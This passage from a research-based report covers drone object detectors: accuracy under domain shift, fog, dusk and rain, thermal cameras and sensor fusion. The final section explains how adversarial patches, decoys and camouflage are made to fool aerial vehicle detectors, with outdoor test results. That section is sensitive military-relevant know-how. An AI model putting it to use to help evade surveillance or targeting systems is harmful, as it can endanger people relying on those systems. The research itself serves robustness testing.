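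|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-L | 15.4, 18.5 | 22.6, 13.1 |
| YOLOv8-L | 13.4, 18.4 | 22.8, 14.7 |
| YOLOv9-C | 13.6, 19.1 | 23.1, 14.3 |
| YOLOv10-X | 13.5, 18.8 | 22.3, 12.9 |
| YOLO11-X | 13.3, 18.8 | 26.7, 10.6 |
| YOLO-World-X | 15.8, 19.2 | 28.3, 14.6 |
| D-FINE-M | 16.9, 23.4 | 26.2, 19.9 |
| RT-DETR-R50 | 17.5, 27.1 | 26.9, 18.9 |
| RT-DETR-R101 | 18.7, 25.8 | 29.7, 21.9 |

RT-DETR-R101, used as downloaded, had the best score on all the footage combined, at 29.3. No model reached 10 on small objects seen from the air under the stricter scoring, which averages results over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

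Fine-tuning on civilian drone images improved every model's results on air views but worsened them on ground views. The models had first been trained mostly on ground-level photographs, and further training on small objects seen from above seems to have overwritten some of what they had learned. YOLO11's strict score on large objects fell from 53.4 to 16.1.

The comparison between air and ground views cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place, because all the air views come from one site in France and all the ground views from one site in Norway, partly in snow. The air views also come from only 13 videos.

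Some of the low scores come from differences in where the box around a vehicle ends, which would hardly matter to an operator. The people who labelled the footage sometimes included a tank's gun barrel in the box, while a model trained on cars left it out. A T-72 is about 7 m long without its gun and 9.5 m with it. If the two boxes otherwise match, their IoU is 0.74, which passes at 0.5 but fails half of the ten minimums in the strict score.

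Merging all vehicles into one class also makes the task easier than a military one. The team counted a detection as "vehicle" if the downloaded model called it a car, bus, train, boat or aeroplane, among other things, so a howitzer labelled "boat" counted as correct. The scores measure how well the models find vehicles, but a model could score 100 and still be unable to tell a tank from a delivery van. The scores also don't show which civilian vehicles a model would mistake for military ones, which matters most for misidentification.

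The definition of "person" may have shifted too. Liezenga and colleagues list only VisDrone's "pedestrian" class as a source of persons for fine-tuning, not its separate "people" class, so the fine-tuned models may have been trained on few examples of people sitting or lying down.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the military setting is still crucial. The low scores support this, but the study did not test it directly, because none of the models was trained on STORE footage. Other experiments have measured how much local images help.

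### A shift made on purpose

Real footage usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to vary only the weather effects. Their dataset, MDS-A, shows a city from directly above, with the same four classes of object throughout.

The researchers made six training sets of 1,000 images each. One had no weather effects. Each of the other five had one strong effect (dust, fog, falling leaves, rain or snow), with the remaining effects set low. They trained a separate DETR detector on each set and tested all six detectors on three further sets in which several effects could be strong at once. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

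Each detector scored between 0.67 and 0.73 on new images made under its own training conditions. The score of the detector trained in clear conditions fell from 0.68 to 0.31 on the first mixed set, 0.15 on the second and 0.41 on the third. The other five detectors scored 0.55 to 0.57 on the first mixed set, 0.31 or 0.32 on the second and 0.48 to 0.57 on the third.

The particular effect a detector had trained on mattered little, as long as it had trained on at least one. The snow and dust detectors did equally well on the first two test sets. One likely reason is that their training images also contained weak versions of the other effects, while the clear set contained none. The fog detector did far better than the clear one on the same two test sets, even though a standard measure ranked the fog images among the least similar to the test images. Visual similarity therefore does not reliably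 predict how well a detector will perform.

Ngu and colleagues also tried rules that discard implausible detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps a vehicle. On the hardest set, the rules raised the clear-trained detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54 and lowered its recall only from 0.14 to 0.13. However, they cannot recover the 86% of objects the detector had already missed.

### New places, heights and cameras

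Detectors can be much less accurate in a new region even when the images have the same resolution. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors to find small vehicles in aerial survey photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah. Each pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground in both sets. The detectors had an average precision of 53 to 63 on the Utah photographs. The same designs scored at least 25.7 points higher when trained on Utah photographs.

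Differences in scenery and vehicles probably explain the gap. The New Zealand images mostly show cars on orderly streets, while Utah has sand, rock and many off-road vehicles. Badly placed boxes don't explain the gap, because a detection counted as correct if its centre was within 1.5 m of the vehicle's centre.

Flying higher leaves fewer pixels on each object, which reduces accuracy even if the detector has trained at that height. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), a study of landmine detection from drones, mean performance fell from 65.1% at 5 m to 25.4% at 20 m. *TDBench* (2025) used simulated views from 5 to 150 m to test models that answer questions about images. Accuracy generally fell with height, but it peaked at 10 m for cars and 15 m for trucks and buses. Below those heights, the models recognised the vehicles less often even though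 each vehicle covered more pixels.

In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of this kind. They trained the transformer RF-DETR to find vehicles in three collections of thermal images, most of them taken from 80 to 120 m. Its mAP was 63.3 on new images from the same collections and 50.8 on Kust4K, an unfamiliar collection with a similar viewpoint. It fell to 25.6 on VTUAV, which was filmed from only 5 to 20 m, although vehicles look larger there. The detector had learned what vehicles look like from high above and did not recognise many of them up close. The camera was also different, so height may not explain the whole drop.

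A detector can lose accuracy when it switches from one thermal camera to another, and the loss depends on the direction of the switch. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) studied detectors that look for drones, rather than detectors carried on them. A detector trained on one dataset, LRDDv3, did fairly well on several others, but detectors trained on greyscale thermal datasets scored below 0.095 out of 1 on LRDDv3. On another dataset, 3% of detections were false when the detector had been trained on that dataset, and up to 76% were false when it had been trained on a different one. The amount of training data did not explain which detectors worked on other datasets.

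### Local images and synthetic ones

Eker and colleagues then added images from the new settings to the training data. Some were real thermal images. Others were colour photographs, which are easier to obtain. The team left these unchanged, converted them to greyscale, or used an image generator to turn them into imitation thermal images.

| Added to the training data | mAP on Kust4K | mAP on VTUAV |
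|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Local colour images | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same images in grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Grey plus imitation thermal images | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real local thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Training on only about 1,000 real thermal images doubled the detector's score on VTUAV. Grey photographs and imitation thermal images together achieved 55% of that gain on VTUAV and 69% of the corresponding gain on Kust4K. Much of this improvement came from the grey photographs alone, probably because they contain the local roads, backgrounds and vehicle sizes. But they don't show which engines are warm, and generated images can't show this reliably.

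Training on generated images can also make results worse. One generator moved some vehicles when it converted the photographs, so the boxes drawn on the originals no longer matched the vehicles' positions. Training on its output lowered both scores by 4.5 points.

The detector's score on its original three collections fell by at most 0.4 points, whereas in the STORE results fine-tuning damaged performance on ground views. Eker and colleagues kept the old images in the training data, while Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned on VisDrone alone. Keeping the old images is an easy precaution if the team still has them.

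Synthetic images are most useful when real ones are very scarce. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, trained RF-DETR to tell 15 types of military vehicle apart. With 150 computer renderings of each type and no photographs, it scored 26.6 at an IoU of 0.5. With eight photographs alone of each type, it scored 62.9, and adding the renderings raised this to 77.8. With 24 photographs alone of each type, it scored 83.1, and adding the renderings raised this by less than five points.

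The test pictures came from the web and mostly show vehicles close up, so the scores would be much lower on pictures taken by a drone at 100 m. The scores do show that a modern detector can learn fine distinctions from few examples when the vehicle fills the picture.

Synthetic images add little when real ones are plentiful. *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026) added generated images to VisDrone's thousands of real ones, and the detector's score rose from 24.5 to 24.8.

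Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues reviewed the wider research in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026). Several studies found that varying the light, background and pose in synthetic images helps more than making the images realistic. Adding a few real images often helps a great deal, possibly because it stops the network from relying on quirks of the rendering software. Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that synthetic data can fully close the gap with real data, because people can't simulate conditions they haven't anticipated.

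### Adapting without labels

Labelling images by hand takes time, so engineers would like a detector to adjust to a new place without it. In one approach, the detector labels unfamiliar images, and the software trains it further on the labels that seem most reliable. The danger is that some of those labels are wrong and the training reinforces the detector's errors.

Fang and colleagues compared five methods that adapt a detector using unlabelled images of the new region. When detectors trained on images of New Zealand were tested on Utah, all five methods lowered the score. Faster R-CNN scored 53.1 unadapted and 29.0 to 49.2 with three of the methods. YOLOv5 scored 63.2 unadapted and 52.3 and 56.0 with the other two. One method helped slightly when the original training images came from DOTA, a more varied collection.

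Fang and colleagues' own method requires only a label saying whether each Utah image contains a vehicle, which is much easier to obtain than bounding boxes. They trained an image generator on these images, used it to make synthetic Utah scenes with automatic labels, and trained the detectors on those scenes. The scores rose substantially, to between 69 and 75, but training on fully labelled Utah images still did better.

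Test-time adaptation adjusts the system during use. Some methods change the network's parameters as images arrive. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe others that leave the detector unchanged and use an image generator to make each new image look more like the training data. They give no results from drones in flight. The generator would have to share a small onboard computer with the detector, and it might remove a real object from the image or add a false one.

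### Larger and open-vocabulary models

Larger networks trained on more images generally perform better when the scene differs from the training data, though not reliably. In the STORE tests, larger models beat smaller ones. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three networks, trained to name the type of scene in aerial images, on two other image collections. A large transformer's accuracy fell by 5 and 7 points, while a small conventional network's fell by 9 and 14.

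The evidence on which type of network copes best is less consistent. The transformers did best on STORE, but one of them, RT-DETR, had trained on more images than most of the YOLO models, which may explain part of its lead. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which DETR, another transformer, coped comparatively badly with unfamiliar images. In Fang and colleagues' Utah test, a transformer scored 55.7, below both versions of YOLO.

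Open-vocabulary detectors let the user type in a category, such as "overturned vehicle", rather than rely on a fixed list of classes. Five of them did poorly when Tsourveloudis tested them, without further training, on 3,592 drone, aircraft and satellite images with 80 classes. The best, OWLv2, found 25% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. YOLO-World found 1.5%.

Confusion between similar classes explains part of the failure. Grounding DINO, another of the five models, found 218 of 86,558 objects when it had to choose among all 80 class names. It found up to 3,409 when Tsourveloudis gave it only the names of the classes present in each image, about three on average. He concludes that confusion over names is the main problem. But the view from above must also be a large part of the difficulty, because the model still missed 96% of the objects with this help, which no one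 could give it in a real search.

*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested SAM 3, a newer model that finds and outlines objects from a text description, on overhead images with 20 classes. SAM 3 scored 16.8 at an IoU of 0.5, less than a point above OWLv2.

These models are more useful as a starting point for training. *DroneFINE* (2026) fine-tuned such detectors on drone images and beat the best earlier VisDrone score in its comparison by 2.3 points. The test images came from the same benchmark as the training images, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would perform in another country or with another camera.

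### Every retrained model is a new model

If local images help this much, a team might want to retrain its detector whenever the season or the front line changes. But training adjusts a great many of the network's parameters together, so engineers who add images of trucks in snow cannot be sure that the detector will perform as well as before on everything else. The fine-tuned YOLO11 in the STORE tests had the same design as the original and scored better on images from the air, but its score on ground views fell by 60%, which tests on drone images alone would not have shown.

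Repeating the training with the same data and settings produces a slightly different model each time, because training involves random choices. Eker and colleagues trained every version of their detector three times. With grey images added, the scores on VTUAV had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Individual errors can vary more than the average score does, so two models with equal scores may miss different vehicles.

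A retrained model may also produce higher or lower confidence scores than the old one, so the team has to reset the threshold, as it does after quantization.

Hodge and colleagues describe a development cycle in which independent testers check each model on data kept apart from its training data and send it back if it fails. During testing, the model can become outdated, which is the problem retraining is meant to fix. If a team retrains every week and testing takes three weeks, its drones must fly with either a model that hasn't been fully tested or one that is at least three weeks out of date.

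## What happens in darkness, fog, smoke, rain and blur?

Poor visibility mostly makes detectors miss objects. In simulated tests on search-and-rescue images, the effect ranged from almost no extra missed people in light rain to every person being missed at dusk. Training on degraded images usually helps more than cleaning up the images before detection. Thermal cameras work in the dark but fail in other conditions.

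### How each condition removes information

A camera forms an image by collecting photons, the particles of light. The number that reaches a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, and this variation appears as noise. In good light, a pixel might collect 10,000 photons from grass and 10,500 from a hiker's jacket, a difference five times the random variation of about 100. After a loss of 4.5 stops, each of which halves the light, the counts are about 450 and 470, and the difference is no larger than the random variation. The sensor's electronics add more noise, which doesn't shrink with the light. A person who covers many pixels may still stand out as a faint patch, but the fine detail disappears.

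A longer exposure collects more light but smears the image. A drone flying at 15 m/s moves 30 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. The camera in the earlier example covers 2.7 cm of ground per pixel from 100 m, so the smear is 11 pixels long, while the person is 18 pixels wide. In bright sun, an exposure of a thousandth of a second would smear the image by only half a pixel.

Fog, haze, smoke and dust scatter light. The usual model is

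I = Jt + A(1 − t)

I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness the object would have in clear air. The transmission, t, is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. A is the airlight, the brightness of the haze itself, which comes from light that haze particles scatter towards the camera. In even haze, t = exp(−βd), where d is the distance to the object and β is how strongly the haze scatters light. If half the light gets through 100 m of haze, a quarter gets through 200 m.

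The airlight adds the same amount to an object and to the ground beside it, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to t. If, on a scale from 0 to 1, the grass is 0.5, the jacket 0.3 and the airlight 0.8, then at a t of 0.25 the camera records 0.725 for the grass and 0.675 for the jacket. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, the difference falls from 51 levels to 13, and at twice the distance it would be 3. A drone can therefore regain contrast by flying lower. Tilting the camera towards the horizon reduces contrast, because the light then passes through more haze.

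Raindrops near the camera appear as streaks that cover parts of small objects and add false edges. More distant drops blur together and lower contrast, as haze does.

### Nine simulated conditions

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) added such effects to two sets of search-and-rescue images. HERIDAL, the collection of mountain photographs described earlier, has 337 people in its 101 test images. SARD consists of drone video frames of actors playing lost or injured people, filmed from lower down, and has 1,097 people in its 862 test frames. The researchers trained three detectors on clear images from each set: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the single-stage YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR. They then tested the detectors in nine conditions, at three strengths each.

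Each detector used the same confidence threshold in every condition, chosen on clear images. Picking the best threshold for each condition afterwards would overstate how well the detectors would work in flight.

The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the highest strength.

| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
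| Standing water | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Firelit haze | 9–40% | 10–41% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Rain reduced recall by at most 11% on SARD but eliminated nearly all of it on HERIDAL, probably because the length of the simulated streaks and blur depends on the width of the image. HERIDAL's images are about six times as wide as SARD's, so the strongest blur is 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, although most people are about the same size in pixels in both. For the camera in the earlier example, forward flight at 15 m/s would cause a 100-pixel smear only if the exposure lasted almost a fifth of a second. The HERIDAL results for rain and blur are therefore weak evidence of how height affects accuracy, and they probably overstate the loss in ordinary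 flight.

Even the scores on clear HERIDAL images may be too high. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images in one repackaged release of the collection were exact copies of training images. The copy used for *AegisBench* may not contain these duplicates.

Some of the misses come from keeping the confidence threshold fixed. In the muddiest water on SARD, YOLO11 had a recall of 19% but an average precision of 41% at an IoU of 0.5. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches at any threshold, so YOLO11 must have drawn correct boxes around at least 41% of the people. More than half of those boxes must have scored below the threshold, and lowering it would recover some of these people.

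### Dusk

Low light did the most damage. The table gives recall on HERIDAL, then on SARD.

| Light lost | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 stops | 45%, 42% | 0%, 26% | 5%, 18% |
| 2.9 stops | 11%, 8% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 1% |
| 4.5 stops | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe a loss of 4.5 stops as a dim dusk exposure, not darkness. The threshold did not cause the poor results this time, because average precision, which takes every threshold into account, was 1 out of 100 or lower for all three detectors. The researchers also trained YOLO11 on SARD three times, and each version found nobody at 4.5 stops.

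At 1.6 stops the images still contained useful information, because Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in the same HERIDAL images where RT-DETR found none. How much remained at 4.5 stops is less clear. The simulation makes images both darker and noisier, and the study did not separate the two effects. The simulation also leaves the images dark, while a real camera would usually lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal. A detector trained on bright images might do better on an amplified image, even a noisy one.

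The researchers also ran the SARD-trained YOLO11 on 300 real night images from VisDrone, and it found 2 of 759 people. This is close to the simulated result, but darkness may not be the only cause. SARD shows actors in open terrain and VisDrone shows lit city streets, so the detector might have missed many of the same people by day. Testing it on daytime images of similar streets would show how much darkness contributed.

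### Equal contrast, different results

At the highest strength, the simulated smoke and dust let through almost the same share of light (25% and 24%) and leave images with almost the same overall contrast. Yet on the SARD dataset, YOLO11 found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. Detection was worse in dust in all 18 comparisons across detectors, datasets and strengths.

The simulated smoke is also grey and smooth, while the dust is brown, patchy and grainy. The grain and patches raise the measured contrast by adding variation to the image, but they don't make a person easier to distinguish from the ground. Colour may matter too. The simulated firelit haze lets through 58% of the light, far more than the smoke does, but its orange tint cut YOLO11's recall on SARD to 10%. Faster R-CNN's recall was higher under the tint, at 41%, and it also did best of the three detectors in dust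 on SARD. These results are consistent with the change of colour causing part of the loss, but nobody has tested this by giving the smoke the dust's colour.

Overall contrast is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will work. A pilot who can make out the landscape through brown dust could easily assume that the detector is working when it is not.

### Why an empty frame hides the failure

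The boxes that detectors still drew in poor visibility were mostly on the right people. With YOLO11 on SARD, they stayed close to their clear-weather positions even in conditions where the detector missed nearly everyone. The operator therefore can't rely on misplaced boxes as a warning that the detector is missing people. If the screen shows no boxes, the operator can't tell whether the area is empty or too dark for the detector.

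In the earlier valley search example, a team that relied on the clear-weather recall of 89% would lower the chance that the hiker is there from 20% to 3% after a flight with no detections. If the detector's recall was actually zero in the conditions of that flight, the flight provided no evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the light during the flight and warning the operator when it falls to a level at which the detector is known to fail.

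Sun glare on water is an exception because it also causes many false alarms, so an operator would at least notice that something was wrong. On SARD, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97% to 51%.

### How well simulated weather predicts real weather

Researchers simulate weather because they can add it to a labelled image without changing anything else, which is rarely possible with real fog. For *HazyDet*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 600 drone photographs in real fog and added simulated haze to 11,000 clear drone images. All the images show cars, trucks and buses from above. A Faster R-CNN trained only on clear drone images had an mAP of 39.5 in the simulated haze and 21.5 in the real fog, so a team relying on the simulated score would have expected nearly twice the accuracy it got. The gap does not prove that real fog is harder, because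 the real photographs show different places and have no clear versions for comparison.

Simulated weather is more useful for comparing models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many models that label every pixel of a street scene. The correlation between the models' scores in simulated and real bad conditions was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. For snow alone it was 0.87, but for fog only 0.35. Scores in simulated frost correlated better with scores in real fog, at 0.68.

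The correlation between the simulated change in brightness and real night was only 0.27, possibly because the standard brightness filter makes images lighter. This figure does not apply directly to *AegisBench*, which simulates darkness more realistically by reducing the light and adding noise. The standard fog filter ignores distance, which matters a lot on a street but less for a drone looking straight down, because everything below it is about equally far away.

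Comparisons in real weather can also mislead, because weather changes more than visibility. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, studied laser scanners on cars and found that detection improved as snowfall got heavier. Vehicles in heavier snow reflected more laser points, perhaps because the snow settled on them made them larger and less shiny. Falling snow by itself still made detection harder. Fog also changes the scene, since fewer people and vehicles are on the streets.

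### Training on degraded images

Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their three SARD detectors further on images that had lost 1.6 or 2.9 stops of light, then tested them on images that had lost 4.5 stops. Recall rose from zero to 19% for YOLO11, 12% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for RT-DETR. These rates are still too low for a search, but they show that the darkest images contain some usable information.

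After retraining, Faster R-CNN gained an average of 3.7 points of recall across the 24 other degraded conditions, while YOLO11 lost 1.9 and RT-DETR lost 4.3. RT-DETR also lost 3 points on clear images. The researchers chose new thresholds after training, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 0.96 to 0.65, which might account for some of its gains. On the real night images, the retrained YOLO11 found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2 before retraining.

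Training on real fog had a larger effect in *HazyDet*. The table shows Feng and colleagues' mAP for Faster R-CNN. Dehazing software is meant to remove haze from an image before detection.

| Training and preparation | Simulated haze | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Clear images only, with the best dehazing | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| Hazy images | 48.7 | 33.4 |

The hazy training images included 400 of the real fog photographs. Another detector, VFNet, scored 25.6 in real fog after training on simulated haze alone, and 35.6 when the 400 real photographs were added. The other 200 real photographs, used for testing, come from the same collection, so the detector may have learned about the places as well as the fog.

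If real fog images are available, simulated ones may add little. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) trained object detectors for driving on simulated fog and then on real fog. With the usual training settings, these detectors did worse than those trained on real fog alone. With better settings, they gained at most 1.2 points.

Two further studies add simulated fog to images of drones in the sky. **They test the detection of drones, so their results do not show how well a drone's own camera finds objects on the ground.** A distant drone is often a small dark shape against plain sky, and once fog removes that contrast there is little else to detect.

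*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested drone detectors on video from a ground camera. A detector trained on clear images scored 56.7 in clear air, 37.3 in the lightest of ten fog levels and 2.2 in the thickest. One trained on equal numbers of clear and foggy images scored 51.5, 49.6 and 9.3 in the same conditions. It scored up to 32 points higher than the first detector in moderate fog, but 5.2 points, or about 9%, lower in clear air. An airport that often has fog might accept that loss.

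The paper says the score fell most steeply at the onset of fog, but the increase in fog from clear air to the lightest level is five times as large as the increases between later levels. For equal increases in fog, the score fell fastest just after that first step. Testing only in clear air and thick fog would miss this. As in *AegisBench*, the boxes the detector still drew remained accurate.

### Cleaning up the image

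Dehazing software estimates t and A and reverses the formula, or uses a network trained to do something similar. This can restore the contrast between the jacket and the grass, but it also amplifies the noise and can blur edges and add false detail.

Feng and colleagues tried nine dehazing programs with the Faster R-CNN trained on clear images. In real fog, the programs' effect on its score ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.7. One program raised the score by 4.5 points in simulated haze but lowered it by 0.9 in real fog. The programs whose output looked most like the clear original did not always improve detection the most.

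In the second study of drones seen against the sky, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) also found that dehazing mainly helps detectors that have never trained on fog. In one video with moderate fog, dehazing raised the tracking score of a YOLO11n detector trained on clear images from 0.27 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A version trained with fog in half its images scored 0.99 without dehazing. In the thickest fog, dehazing lowered the score of a larger fog-trained detector, YOLO11s, from 0.58 to 0.11.

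Brightening night images may be more useful. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) describes software that enhances dark drone photographs before an unchanged bridge-damage detector is run on them. On real night images, the software raised the detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 12.3 to 25.2. That is still low, and detecting cracks and holes at close range is a different problem from detecting a hiker a few pixels wide.

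Combining several frames may also help, because rain streaks move between frames while a parked car stays put. Pouladi and colleagues cite tests in real bad weather (van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions*) as evidence that combining frames can make detection more reliable.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so it works without light. Venkat and Anjali trained YOLO11n on thermal drone images and tested it on recordings not used in training. It found 54.5% of the people, with 0.14 false alarms per image. Published results on the same images may look better because the official training and test sets share recordings. A much smaller detector's recall fell from 33% to 12% when no recording appeared in both sets.

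Thermal cameras can help find people under trees. Venkat and Anjali describe a system by Schedl and colleagues that combines thermal images taken along the flight path, so that the leaves blur away while a person on the ground stays sharp. It found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments. But the drone flew at a height of 35 m and a speed of only 1 m/s, and it covered about 6 hectares in eight flights. At that rate, a square kilometre would take more than 130 flights.

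The system also needs people to be warmer than their surroundings. On a hot afternoon, rocks and bare ground can be as warm as a person's skin or clothing, and the person then fades into the background. Engineers call this thermal crossover. *Who Cares about the Weather?* (2023) notes that thermal detectors also tend to get worse over time as changing weather alters the heat patterns of objects and backgrounds. Public data may not reveal this, since most thermal datasets show good weather, according to *Descriptor LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset LYNRED MDS* (2026).

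Many thermal cameras also have low resolution, with images only 640 pixels wide, no larger than the shrunken photograph in which the hiker was about 2 pixels wide. To capture more detail, the drone has to fly lower or use a narrower view, so it searches less ground at a time.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* describes several faults of thermal cameras. The uncooled sensors in most long-wave thermal cameras react slowly, so moving objects leave a trail. Many cameras briefly interrupt the video to recalibrate. Most also adjust the brightness of each frame to suit the whole scene, so the same person can look brighter or darker from one moment to the next. In the study's tests, which again involved detecting drones rather than detecting targets from drones, the best detector missed more than 40% of its targets. It missed more when they were tiny, in front of cluttered city backgrounds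 or close to the background's temperature.

Thermal cameras can see through some smoke and thin haze, but thick fog blocks much of the infrared too, because its droplets are about as large as the wavelengths the cameras use. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports that fog and light rain hampered both the ordinary and the thermal cameras searching the sky during the 36-hour closure of London's Gatwick Airport after drone sightings.

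### Combining sensors

A drone can carry both kinds of camera and combine their output, which engineers call sensor fusion. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) distinguishes three types. Early fusion joins the images before detection, so the network can learn from both together, but the images have to line up closely. Mid fusion joins the feature maps inside the network. Late fusion runs two separate detectors and merges their results, which is more flexible.

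When one camera fails, how many people the system finds depends on the rule for merging the two detectors' results. If the colour detector finds nobody at dusk and the thermal detector finds 54.5% of the people, a system that requires both to agree will find nobody. One that accepts a detection from either will find 54.5%, but in daytime it will also report every false alarm that sun glare causes in the colour images.

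Early and mid fusion can fail less visibly, because noise from one camera can disturb what the network learns from the other. *EGM-Det* (2026) warns that a fused detector may pass on unreliable signals when the two images disagree, and that on a drone, which camera is more reliable can change quickly with light, background and target size. *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping a separate branch for each camera and passing only the most promising candidate objects between them. This reduces the influence of a badly degraded image, provided the software can identify the good candidates.

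## Can patterns, decoys and camouflage deceive a detector?

Patterns, decoys and camouflage can all deceive a detector, but the evidence is uneven. Printed patterns hid cars from detectors in some outdoor tests but had no effect in another. Most of these tests used old detectors whose inner workings the researchers knew. Claims from the war in Ukraine about how well software handles decoys and camouflage come from interviews and news reports, not from tests.

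### What each one does

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a detector miss or mislabel an object. Its effect depends on what the particular network has learned. A decoy, such as a dummy tank, imitates a real object closely enough for the detector to report it as real. Camouflage reduces the visible evidence of an object. Paint or a net lowers its contrast and breaks up its outline, and a tree or a roof can hide it completely.

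| Deception | Usual error by the detector | What a person sees in the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | Misses a real car | A car with a strange pattern on it |
| Decoy | Reports a tank where there is none | A tank, if the imitation is good |
| Camouflage | Misses a real tank | Foliage or bare ground, or part of a tank |

Decoys and camouflage can fool people as well as software. A patch generally fools only software, but it can still keep an object from an operator's attention. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes surveillance in which software searches the drone footage and an operator confirms or rejects what it finds. If the software misses an aircraft, the operator never sees the image, even if the patch would have been obvious to them.

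The categories of pattern, decoy and camouflage overlap. A patterned patch hides part of a car, as a camouflage net does, and some patterns make a detector report objects that don't exist, as a decoy does.

### How a patch lowers the score

Researchers make a patch by keeping the detector's trained network fixed and adjusting the patch's pattern until the network's score for the object is as low as possible. The pattern often looks like coloured blotches. It works because the network responds to textures and shapes that nobody chose, some of which strongly lower its score for "car".

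A pattern that fools a detector in a digital image may fail when printed. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a distant camera blurs fine detail, so researchers optimise for printable colours and smooth changes between them. The pattern also has to work when the car turns or the light changes, so they usually optimise it over many simulated views. These requirements rule out many patterns that would work well in a single image.

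Any sheet laid over a car hides some of it, so a fair test compares a patch optimised to fool the detector with a random pattern of the same size. Woo and Lee (2026) made this comparison in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* by inserting patterns onto car roofs in aerial images of a street. Their detector's mAP fell from 56.2 without a pattern to 20.0 with random patterns and 6.0 with optimised ones, so random patterns produced nearly three quarters of the total fall. The difference was clearer in the detection scores, which random patterns lowered by 29% on average and optimised ones by 73%.

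### From simulation to outdoor tests

Adhikari and colleagues made one of the first attempts to hide objects from an aerial detector. They inserted patterns into pictures of aircraft from the DOTA benchmark and ran YOLOv2, an early version of YOLO, on them. They counted its detections in the original pictures as correct, so its average precision without a pattern was 100 by definition. A small optimised pattern lowered it to 37.8, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 94.0. A larger pattern lowered it to 5.6, but noise of that size also lowered it to 52.3. Patterns worked much less well when they were beside the aircraft instead of on top of it, or when they were less colourful.

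The researchers expected a printed version to have a similar effect but had not tested one. Several other early studies had not tested printed versions either, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022).

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first tests of printed patterns filmed from above. The researchers put patterns on the roofs of three cars, or on the ground around them, and filmed a street from a tenth floor and a car park from a drone at 60 m. The patterns lowered the average scores that YOLOv3 gave the cars by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, place and light.

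Whether a lower score hides a car depends on the detector's confidence threshold. In one image from the car park, two cars that normally scored above 0.9 scored 0.32 and 0.40. Both would disappear from the operator's screen at a threshold of 0.5 but stay on it at 0.3. Du and colleagues compared the printed patterns only with bare cars. In their simulations, random patterns on the roofs lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, so some of the reduction in the outdoor tests probably came from covering the roof.

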